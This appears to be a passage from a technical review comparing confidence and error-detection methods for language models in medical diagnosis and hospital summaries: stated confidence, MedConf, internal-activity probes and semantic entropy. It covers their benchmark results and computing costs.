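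In Ren and colleagues' benchmark, stated confidence tracked overall accuracy much better than it identified individual errors. As GPT-4.1 received more of each case, its average confidence and accuracy rose together, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets. But the best AUROC for stated confidence was only 0.682 on DDXPlus, 0.628 on MediTOD and 0.642 on MedQA. A model could produce this pattern by stating higher confidence whenever it has read more about the patient, whether or not its diagnosis is right.

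The wording of the request matters too. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for five guesses instead of one, the correlation on DDXPlus fell from 0.989 to 0.269. Some of the drop may have occurred because the five-guess prompt asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain. In the appendicitis example, the researchers asked for confidence, but the model rated the "uncertainty" of its answer as 60. They recorded this as a confidence of 60, although it could equally mean a confidence of 40.

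Stated confidence also varied most in the test with reworded repetitions of what the patient had already said. The table gives the variation between the three conditions, as a percentage of the mean, for the overall average and for single cases:

| Score | Variation of the overall average | Variation per case |
|---|---|---|
| MedConf | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| Mean token probability | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| Agreement between answers | 4.9% | 24.3% |
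| Stated confidence | 11.7% | 47.6% |

Stated confidence varied roughly as much as scores of 30, 60 and 90 for the same patient would. A clinic that used a fixed threshold could therefore accept or reject the same diagnosis depending on whether the patient repeated a sentence.

The other rows need careful interpretation. Part of the variation in agreement is probably chance. With 15 answers, agreement on a diagnosis that the model gives two thirds of the time would vary by about 18 percent even with identical input. Dilution, by contrast, makes the mean token probability vary less.

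### Checking the diagnosis against its usual symptoms

MedConf, the method that Ren and colleagues developed, also ends with a number written by the model, but makes the model go through the evidence first:

1. The model reads the patient's information and writes a diagnosis.
2. It picks out the main keyword, and a search program retrieves the 15 best-matching passages from PubMed, StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia.
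3. The model turns the passages into a symptom profile, which lists the symptoms and findings expected with the disease and rates the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak.
4. It marks each item as supported, missing or contradicted, quotes the patient's words where they are relevant, and writes a score from 0 to 100.

For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the profile for appendicitis had eight items. The patient's words supported two of them, nausea (strong) and fever (moderate), and contradicted none. The six missing items included two strong ones, pain in the lower right abdomen and tenderness there on examination. The model gave a score of 30, compared with 76 for mean token probability, 67 for agreement and 60 for stated confidence. The low score is sensible because the patient's three symptoms fit many illnesses.

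MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of model and collection:

| Model and cases | MedConf | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.722 | 0.670 (stated confidence) |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.687 | 0.636 (stated confidence) |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.796 | 0.766 (mean token entropy) |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.795 | 0.682 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.672 | 0.628 (stated confidence) |
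| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.690 | 0.667 (comparison of several answers) |

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on a benchmark that varies how much information the model has about the patient, which is what MedConf is built to assess. Some of MedConf's leads are small for datasets of about 200 cases. However, it was compared with the best of many rival methods, chosen after the results were known, which favours the rivals. The first figure in the table is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 0.772 for what appears to be the same test.

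In that second test, the method depended on nearly all of its parts. Its AUROC fell to 0.670 without the literature search, 0.657 without the symptom profile and 0.639 without the importance ratings. Plain stated confidence also scored 0.670 on the same cases, so the extra steps seem to help only in combination.

The profile covers only the disease the model proposed. Fever, cough and aching muscles support influenza and COVID-19 about equally, so either diagnosis could score well. A correct diagnosis could score badly if the patient has unusual symptoms. The choice of synonym may also affect the score a little, because the search program matches keywords and could find different passages for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

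### Probes that read internal activity

Probes learn from examples already judged right or wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented details, and two other teams have built probes for customer support and for hospital records.

Huang and colleagues trained a probe for the Capital One system that withholds doubtful answers. Support staff rated answers with a thumbs up or down, and experts then reviewed a sample for correctness and completeness. The finished answer goes through Llama 3.1 8B a second time, and the probe reads the model's internal activity for each token in order. It gives one score for the whole answer, so nobody has to choose between the mean, product and minimum of the token probabilities. The training examples determine how much each token affects the score. But the score can't show which term in an answer is doubtful.

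The probe had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. Without filtering, 90 percent of the system's answers were right. Withholding 30 percent of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 95 percent, though by the same figures about four fifths of the withheld answers were also right. That may suit a bank that would rather give no answer than a wrong one, but a clinic would have to review all the withheld answers.

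*Reverse Probing*, by Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), scores individual tokens in hospital discharge summaries. Medical experts had reviewed 200 summaries, half written by doctors and half by language models, and marked the passages that the patient's hospital record didn't support. The researchers ran each summary through a model twice, once with the record and once without it, and gave a classifier up to 886 measurements per token. If the record supports a statement, removing the record should noticeably change the model's predictions.

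Only 7 percent of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2 percent of those in the other summaries were unsupported. Xiao and colleagues therefore emphasise AUPRC, which is high when a method finds rare cases without many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on the first set and 0.02 on the second.

| Summaries | Reverse Probing, range over six models | Best rival for each model |
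|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | 0.36–0.60 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Written by language models | 0.19–0.31 | 0.13–0.21 |

The advantage is large for the doctors' summaries, but with Llama 3.1 70B it almost disappears for the model-written ones (0.194 against 0.183). The comparison also favours Reverse Probing, because it was trained on the experts' markings and the rival methods were not. Each test set had only 20 summaries, and the model-written set contained about 23 unsupported passages.

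With this method, the user must still combine token scores into a score for a term. However, the experts marked whole passages, so the classifier learns to flag every token in an unsupported name, including the later ones that are easy to predict. Averaging its scores should therefore cause less dilution than averaging token probabilities, although Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. One of the two most useful measurements was the average probability of the neighbouring tokens. They attribute its usefulness to medical concepts spanning several tokens.

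Tan and colleagues' results show that probes can detect some errors that the model repeats every time. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy. But probes may do worse on unfamiliar material. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science questions, or the reverse, its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.69 to 0.79. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a simple trained classifier averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy and a probe's output in one small classifier.

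### What the scores cost

The table gives the number of model runs needed to produce and score one answer. In each run, the model either writes a new answer or only reads an existing one.

| Score | Model runs | Access needed | Judged examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 1 | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text | None |
| MedConf | 4, plus a literature search | Text | None |
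| Agreement between answers | 10 to 15 | Text | None |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 10 to 15, plus grouping | Text | None |
| Semantic entropy, standard | 10 to 15, plus grouping | Token probabilities | None |
| Huang and colleagues' probe | 2 | Internal activity | Answers reviewed by experts |
| Reverse Probing | 2, on a finished text | Internal activity | Passages marked by experts |

Grouping can add many small calls. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure needs 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten answers agree, and can need 90 if they all differ. A clinic can generate the ten answers in parallel to save time, but it still pays for all ten. MedConf needs fewer runs, but they have to happen one after another, and Ren and colleagues list the delay among its limitations.

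A model reads a finished text much faster than it writes a new one, because it can process all the text's tokens at once. Reverse Probing took 17 minutes for 100 summaries on one GPU, including training the classifier, while semantic entropy took seven to eight hours. The difference would be smaller for a short diagnosis, since the researchers had the model explain every sentence of every summary ten times. Huang and colleagues cut the average delay from 221 to 139 milliseconds, with about the same accuracy, by reading the activity halfway through the network instead of at the end.

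These times do not include the experts' work. Judging whether an answer is right takes less time than marking every unsupported passage in a hospital summary. But a hospital that changed models would have to repeat at least some of this work, because each probe is fitted to the internal activity of one network. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot use probes at all. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, which also returns no token probabilities, the hospital can use only scores that need just the text.
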